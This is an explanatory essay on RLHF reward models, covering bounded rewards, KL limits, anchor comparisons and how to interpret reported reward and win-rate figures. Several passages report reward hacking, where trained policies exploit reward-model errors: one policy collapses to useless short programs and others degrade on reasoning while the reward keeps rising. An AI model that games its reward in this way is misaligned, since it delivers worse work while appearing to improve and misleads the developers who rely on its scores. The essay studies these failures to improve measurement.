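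Two of the researchers checked the automated judging on 200 examples from the Gemma2-2B policy trained with the sigmoid on Anthropic's data. One preferred the policy's response to the starting model's in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, while the AI judge, GPT-5-nano, did so in 68.5%. Each researcher agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of examples, and they agreed with each other on 78%. This supports the AI judge's overall win rate for that policy. But the check doesn't directly confirm the comparison between methods, because the sample included no responses from raw-score policies and a different judge produced the results in the table.

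### Is a bounded reward enough?

A bounded reward does limit how far the optimal policy can move. The reference policy has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so the optimal policy must do at least as well after paying its penalty:

(average reward of π*) − β · KL ≥ (average reward of π_ref).

Rearranging gives

KL ≤ [(average reward of π*) − (average reward of π_ref)] / β.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the average reward can rise by at most 1, so the KL divergence is at most 1/β. With β = 0.005, the coefficient Fu and colleagues used, the limit is 200 nats. For Preference as Reward, it is 100 nats. When both responses come from the starting model, each is equally likely to have the higher score, so the average reward starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5.

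Even 100 nats is a very loose limit, since best-of-n with 1,000 samples uses only 5.9 nats. Suppose nearly every response has a reward of 0.5, and one meaningless response that the reward model overrates has a reward of 1. With β = 0.005, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that response relative to the others by e^100. Even if the reference policy gives it a probability of e^(−90), or about one in 10^39, the optimal policy would produce it almost every time.

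The optimum is usually much closer to the reference policy, because high scores are seldom that rare. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use a bounded reward for which the divergence can be worked out exactly. Each response's reward is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. For the reference policy, these rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the constant that normalises the optimal policy is

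Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1).

When β is small, the optimal policy's average reward is about 1 − β. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is that average divided by β, minus log Z, or about log(1/β) − 1. With β = 0.005, the divergence is 4.3 nats, the same as for best-of-n with 200 samples. The average reward is 0.995, so a typical response outscores all but about one in 200 of the reference policy's responses. A developer who estimated the ranks from ten reference responses would give most of the policy's responses the same reward of 1.

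A policy can fail well within the 200-nat limit. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports using GRPO and a learned reward model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short programs. The learned reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615, but the reward from running the programs peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the policy settled on useless answers about 17 tokens long. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 1.35. Even if that figure is an average per token, as training software often reports, the total is only about 23 nats per answer.

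Bounding the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure in which a policy gets an enormous average reward at a tiny KL divergence. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can rise by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.01 nats can add at most about 0.07.

But bounding doesn't correct wrong rankings. Suppose a good response has a centred score of 2, and the reward model wrongly gives a bad one a score of 30. The sigmoid reduces the gap from 28 points to 0.12. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the bad response relative to the good one by 1.13 when β = 1, but by about 23 billion when β = 0.005.

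In experiments by Fu and colleagues, policies still over-optimised some bounded rewards. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on the raw score, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward rose. The policy trained on the sigmoid reward showed the same divergence and finished at about 62%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, reached about 74%. In another run, they moved the steep part of the sigmoid to a centred score of 3. That reward also lay between 0 and 1, but the policy learned slowly at first and over-optimised later.

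They also found that the reward model's preference probabilities tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements only up to about 0.8. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of 1.4, so the sigmoid reward keeps rising with the score beyond the point where scores are reliable.

A bounded reward can still be inaccurate on the policy's own responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares two probability-based rewards during reinforcement learning on questions with an answer key. Across 25,600 of the policy's answers per run, the calibrated reward had a calibration error of 7.4%, compared with 14.1% for a judge that used ordinary softmax probabilities. The calibrated reward's average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, even as the answers changed. Both rewards had the same bounds, so bounding can't explain the difference.

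### Losing the difference between good responses

A curve that flattens at high scores also shrinks real differences between good responses. If two responses have centred scores of 5 and 6, the sigmoid reduces the gap from 1 to 0.004. This is useful when the gap is an error, but when the second response is better, training does little to make the policy favour it. The sigmoid is just as flat for very bad responses, whereas the log-sigmoid still rewards improving them.

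*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of rewards bunching near the top of a scale. An 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed test set, but late in training it gave almost the same reward to all four responses in each group examined. Rewards from a 1.7-billion-parameter judge varied more, and training on them produced a better policy. The researchers examined only eight groups for each judge, so the example is mainly illustrative.

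GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation stretches such small differences back to full size, along with any noise in them.

### Counting wins against anchor responses

Several groups now build a bounded reward by counting how often a response beats a set of comparison responses, called anchors. They often use a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict on which is better. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the probability of the verdict makes a poor reward. When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the model states it, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. For a version that rated one response at a time, 42% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9.

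One alternative compares each response with eight anchor responses from a fixed reference policy and gives 0.1 points for each win. The method was tested by training Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and evaluating it on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward, from 8-billion-parameter models | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | 33.2% |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8% |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4% |
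| Wins against eight anchors, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3% |

The extra comparisons alone don't explain the gain. With 3-billion-parameter judges and the same number of queries, averaging the verdict probabilities gave 30.1% and counting wins against anchors gave 35.8%. But the researchers selected the best checkpoint from each run, so these figures don't show whether counting wins prevents a later decline. If a judge favours long answers, counting wins will still reward length, because long answers will beat more anchors.

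Fixed anchors keep the standard constant. If the anchors came from the current policy, they would improve along with it, and the same response would receive a lower reward over time. The drawback of fixed anchors is that the policy can become much better than they are. Once it wins 95% of its comparisons, about two-thirds of its responses will beat all eight anchors if the results are independent, and those responses all receive the maximum reward. Using 8 to 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256, perhaps because the extra anchors were too similar to one another.

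Anchors can also be too strong. *QUEST* (2026), a system for training research agents, first graded reports against a checklist, but about half of the scores were close to the maximum. It then compared each report with one from a stronger teacher model. The model being trained lost nearly every comparison early on, so almost every reward was zero and useless for training.

An anchor drawn from the current policy avoids both extremes. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a method that picks one of the policy's responses to a prompt at random as the anchor and compares every other response with it, in both orders to reduce position bias.

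In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the response chosen as the anchor also gets a reward, averaged over all its comparisons with the other responses. The anchor is always about as good as the others, so the comparisons keep producing both wins and losses. But the average reward no longer shows whether the policy is improving.

Comparing responses with a single anchor takes little compute but loses detail, because two responses that both beat the anchor can be hard to tell apart. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on travel-planning tasks with groups of eight responses.

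| How the judge ranked each group | Comparisons per group | Win rate of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Knockout tournament, seeded by the anchor | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The model scored 16.4% before reinforcement learning, so even one anchor helped considerably. The knockout tournament recovered nearly all of the remaining benefit with half as many comparisons as testing every pair. Zhang and colleagues convert each ranking into evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. These rewards can't bunch at the top, however good the policy becomes. But the best of eight plans gets a reward of 1 whether the plans are terrible or excellent. When the plans are almost equally good, the judge's errors can determine which gets 1 and which gets 0.

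## How to read a reported reward number

Suppose a developer reports that a language model's average reward rose from 1.2 to 5.2 during fine-tuning. Neither average means much alone, because the zero is arbitrary. The difference is meaningful if the same reward model scored responses to the same prompts both times. In that case, the 4-point rise shows that this reward model scores the fine-tuned model's responses higher on average, but not that people prefer them. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a score gap of 4 into a 98% chance of being preferred. That figure is a prediction based on the reward model's scores, and people may choose the new model's responses at a different rate.

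### An average gap is not a win rate

Applying the sigmoid to an average reward gain can give a badly wrong estimate of how often people prefer the new response, even if the reward model is perfectly calibrated. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, we have to convert each prompt's gain into a probability before averaging. Suppose half of the prompts gain 10 points and the other half lose 2. The average gain is 4, which the sigmoid converts to a 98% chance that people prefer the new response. Converting each prompt's gain first gives 99.995% for the first half and 12% for the second, which averages 56%.

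| Change across prompts | Average gap | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt gains 4 | 4 | 98% |
| Half gain 10, half lose 2 | 4 | 56% |
| 5% gain 80, the rest stay the same | 4 | 52.5% |
| 90% gain 1, 10% lose 29 | −2 | 66% |

In the third row, a few very large scores account for the whole gain. In the last row, the average reward falls even though people would prefer the new response on most prompts.

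Converting an average score gap into a probability can overstate how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* gives results for a strong reward model on 985 labelled pairs. The chosen responses averaged 4.25 and the rejected ones 1.60. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap into 93%, but the model ranked only 76% to 78% of the pairs correctly. If the gaps for individual pairs were roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 3.6 would explain the difference, because about a quarter of the pairs would then have a negative gap.

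### Converting a gap into Elo points

Under the Elo system, a player who is E points ahead wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−E/400)). This equals the Bradley-Terry probability for a score gap d when 10^(E/400) = e^d, so

E = (400 / ln 10) · d ≈ 174 · d.

A reward gap of 4 corresponds to about 695 Elo points, but a win rate of 56%, as in the example where half the prompts lose 2 points, corresponds to only about 42. The conversion to Elo therefore has to use the average win probability, unless the gap is about the same on every prompt.

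Bai and colleagues, who use this conversion, say a reader can trust it only if the reward model is calibrated, the responses resemble its training data, and their scores fall within the range that the calibration test covered. The people who use the language model must also resemble the annotators. Fine-tuning can produce responses that differ from the training data or score outside the tested range, which helps explain why Anthropic's reward model overestimated its policy's gain.

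Developers can avoid these assumptions by calculating Elo from actual comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this with an in-house arena, and reports that better supervised training raised the model's Elo by about 100 points before reinforcement learning began. It also gives the implied win rate against a fixed opponent, which rose from roughly 24% to 37%. Including the win rate helps because the effect of a 100-point gain depends on the starting point. Such a gain raises a 50% win rate to 64%, but a 90% win rate only to 94%.

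### The same prompts and the same settings

A change of prompts alone can raise a reported reward by 4 points. In *Rufus-Air*, which describes how Amazon trained an open language model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one Skywork reward model to score the responses in three public preference datasets.

| Dataset | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 |
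| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 |

They warn against ranking the datasets by these scores because the scores have no shared zero. Some of the difference may still reflect quality, since the chosen HH-RLHF responses average 79 tokens and the chosen Arena responses average 1,055. Either way, a developer with a test set of chosen HH-RLHF responses could raise its average score by 4 points by replacing 19% of them with chosen Arena responses.

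Errors in the scoring software can also change raw scores. Interconnects scored one set of responses twice with the same reward model, first with the wrong chat template (the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's) and then with the right one. The average score rose from 2.68 to 3.61 for chosen responses and by about as much for rejected ones, so the gap barely changed. A developer who corrected the template halfway through a project could mistake this rise for progress. A different reward model handled batches incorrectly and gave five copies of the same text scores between −1.98 and −2.74.

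### Every reward model has its own scale

The scores of two reward models aren't comparable even if both models rank responses equally well. Suppose a second reward model always outputs three times the first model's score, minus 10. It ranks every pair of responses the same way, so it has the same accuracy on every benchmark, but a rise from 1.2 to 5.2 on the first model becomes a rise from −6.4 to 5.6 on the second.

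*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) measures how much scales vary in practice. The researchers had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There are about 128,000 such answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The table shows four of the ten models, with standard deviations calculated from the published variances.

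| Reward model | Average score | Standard deviation | A 4-point rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | −30.4 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B, version 0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| QRM, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.1 | 0.18 | 22 |

The first two rows are versions of one product, and their averages differ by 21 points, so a report that names the reward model without its version leaves the scale unknown. Most one-token answers are nonsense, so the spread would be different for ordinary responses, but there is no reason to expect the scales to match for those responses either.

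*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1 across a dataset, to compare the models fairly. It then records only which response in each pair scored higher, which rescaling can't change. If it had used the size of the gaps between scores, each model's unit would have depended on the highest and lowest scores in the dataset.

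### Disagreements that rescaling can't remove

Christian and colleagues also found real differences between reward models' rankings. All the rankings were positively correlated, but two models from the same developer had different top words, "LOVE" and "freedom". One gave its lowest scores mainly to violent words and slurs, and the other mainly to fragments of computer code. Reward models built on the same base model tended to rank answers more similarly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested this directly by training reward models on different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data. The differences between base models carried over into the reward models.

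Even a change of random seed can alter which response a reward model scores highest. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a network that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. For the 3-billion-parameter version, accuracy on helpfulness averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time.

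Each reward model also gave the responses it selected higher scores than the other models did, and the difference was largest between models with different pretraining seeds. The average reward from the model that selected the responses is therefore inflated.

Two later papers measured how much a single response's score varies across reward models. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compared ten models trained under identical conditions. The median variance of a chosen response's score ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about 2 points. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found variances between 3 and 14, although its ten models shared one network and differed only in their output layers. The gaps between responses' scores also varied in both papers, so different offsets can't fully explain the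 variation.

If retrained reward models' scores for the same response vary with a standard deviation of 2, two of these models would quite often score it 4 points apart. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise, but not a shift that one model applies to every response. If a developer measured a reward of 1.2 with one reward model and 5.2 with a retrained one, retraining the reward model could account for some or all of the rise.

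### Why benchmarks report accuracy

Benchmarks can compare reward models with completely different scales by ignoring the size of the scores. In *RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) rank models on a leaderboard using only which response in each pair scores higher.

Accuracy is a good measure for choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling, which also uses only the order of the scores. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by using each to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the responses chosen was 0.87.

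Accuracy predicted PPO results much less well. The same researchers trained policies with 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark worked about equally well. Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself.

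One likely reason is that benchmarks test the wrong responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to responses that the current policy generates, while benchmarks mostly contain text from other models. It also finds that the spread of scores across a policy's responses to one prompt affects how well training works. Accuracy doesn't measure this spread, since a pair won by 0.01 points counts as much as a pair won by 20.

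### What a rising reward curve supports

A reward curve is good evidence of how well an optimiser raises the reward. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with a new algorithm, DPPO, on two language models, using the same Skywork reward model throughout. DPPO raised the reward faster and finished higher on both, which supports the claim that it is better at raising this score. The curves can't show that DPPO produces better language models, because a faster optimiser may also reach over-optimisation sooner. For one of the models, the paper also reports a separate test, in which DPPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Plotting reward against KL divergence would have shown whether DPPO gets more reward for the same movement away from the starting model or moves further.

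*Rufus-Air* presents two reward curves for its final training stage. One covers the training prompts, from HH-RLHF, and the other covers Arena-Hard v2 prompts that the policy did not train on. The second curve tests whether the gains extend to new prompts. However, the same Skywork model scored both sets, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors could raise both curves.

Chang and colleagues state that both curves show the reward being optimised, and they report win rates separately. Claude Sonnet 4 compared the policy's responses with those of an early GPT-4, and the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The evidence that the stage improved the responses comes from these win rates, which rely on a single judge. The researchers also monitored the same prompts during training, so the win rates may be slightly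 too high if the monitoring influenced their choice of checkpoint.

The length penalty is one part of their method that does depend on the arbitrary zero. It lowers the score of an over-long response only if the raw score is positive, so it would apply to many more responses if every raw score were 10 points higher.

In one of their failed experiments, they trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, and the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward curve alone would have looked like modest progress. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar failure with a helpfulness reward model, where performance on complex reasoning fell as the policy exploited the reward.

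The run with the higher final reward can be the worse one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports on policies trained for counselling and creative writing, either on the reward model alone or with added penalties that changed during training. The reward-only runs usually had the higher reward, but their scores on outside benchmarks began to fall, and the runs with penalties finished with better responses. Beam's developers detected the same kind of failure with their held-out Elo scores, which peaked early and then collapsed under their first training recipe.

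### More informative ways to report a gain

Reporting only the differences between scores removes the effect of their arbitrary zero point. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested their reward model for gender bias by having it score sentences that combined 76 occupations with 12 matched pairs of gendered terms, such as "The CEO was a lady". They wrote that the scores are "not directly meaningful", so they compared the gaps between matched terms, such as "mother" and "father", with the gaps between terms for the same gender. The same-gender gaps were at least as large as the gaps between matched terms, and they concluded that the reward model had no substantial bias.

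Comparing score gaps with a second set of gaps from the same reward model also removes the scale. But "gentleman" and "boyfriend" mean different things, so the gap between them can be wide for reasons unrelated to bias. A small but consistent preference for one gender could go unnoticed when compared with such gaps.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) count how often a reward model scores the female version of a sentence above the male one, and report the log-odds. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model had the strongest lean of the five they studied, favouring the male version in about 73% of pairs. Judged by the raw gap between the two scores, a model called Eurus would have appeared more biased than Skywork. The average size of the gap for an occupation was 26.98 for Eurus and 1.25 for Skywork, a difference Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute to Eurus's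 unbounded scale. But log-odds don't measure the size of the gap, so a gap of 0.001 in the same direction in every pair would look like an extreme bias.

Expressing a reward gain in standard deviations keeps some information about its size. In their study of how gains grow with the number of comparisons, Aouad and colleagues subtract the reference policy's average reward on each prompt and divide by a fixed standard deviation. A rise of 4 points is very large if the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1, but it is only half a standard deviation if they have a standard deviation of 8. The divisor has to stay fixed because dividing by the current policy's standard deviation would change the unit during training.

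A single standard deviation can still hide differences between prompts. *InfAlign* scored 100 reference responses to each of 10 prompts and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank changed from prompt to prompt. One extra point might lift a response past half of the reference responses on one prompt and past hardly any on another. Reporting the average percentile avoids this, though percentiles bunch near 100 once the policy beats nearly all the reference responses.

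None of these units corrects the reward model's errors, so a developer also needs a judge that the policy was not trained against. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model, but it was trained on the same preference data, so they also used PaLM 2 to compare responses. They collected eight PaLM 2 verdicts for each order of a pair, and the majority decided the winner.

Two judges can both score a policy higher after training but differ on the size of the gain. For the same trained models, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an average gain of 10.8 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 6.1 with Doubao-lite, and warns against comparing absolute scores across judges.

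Human comparisons are the most direct test of whether people prefer the new responses, though the result depends on who judges and what they ask. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred its final 2022 model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution that this may not hold for real-world tasks.

How ties are counted can also change a win rate. In a separate test, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* counts a win only if the judge prefers the same response in both presentation orders, and leaves ties and inconsistent verdicts out of the total. If a policy wins on 30 prompts, loses on 20 and ties on 50, its win rate is 60% by this method and 55% if each tie counts as half a win.
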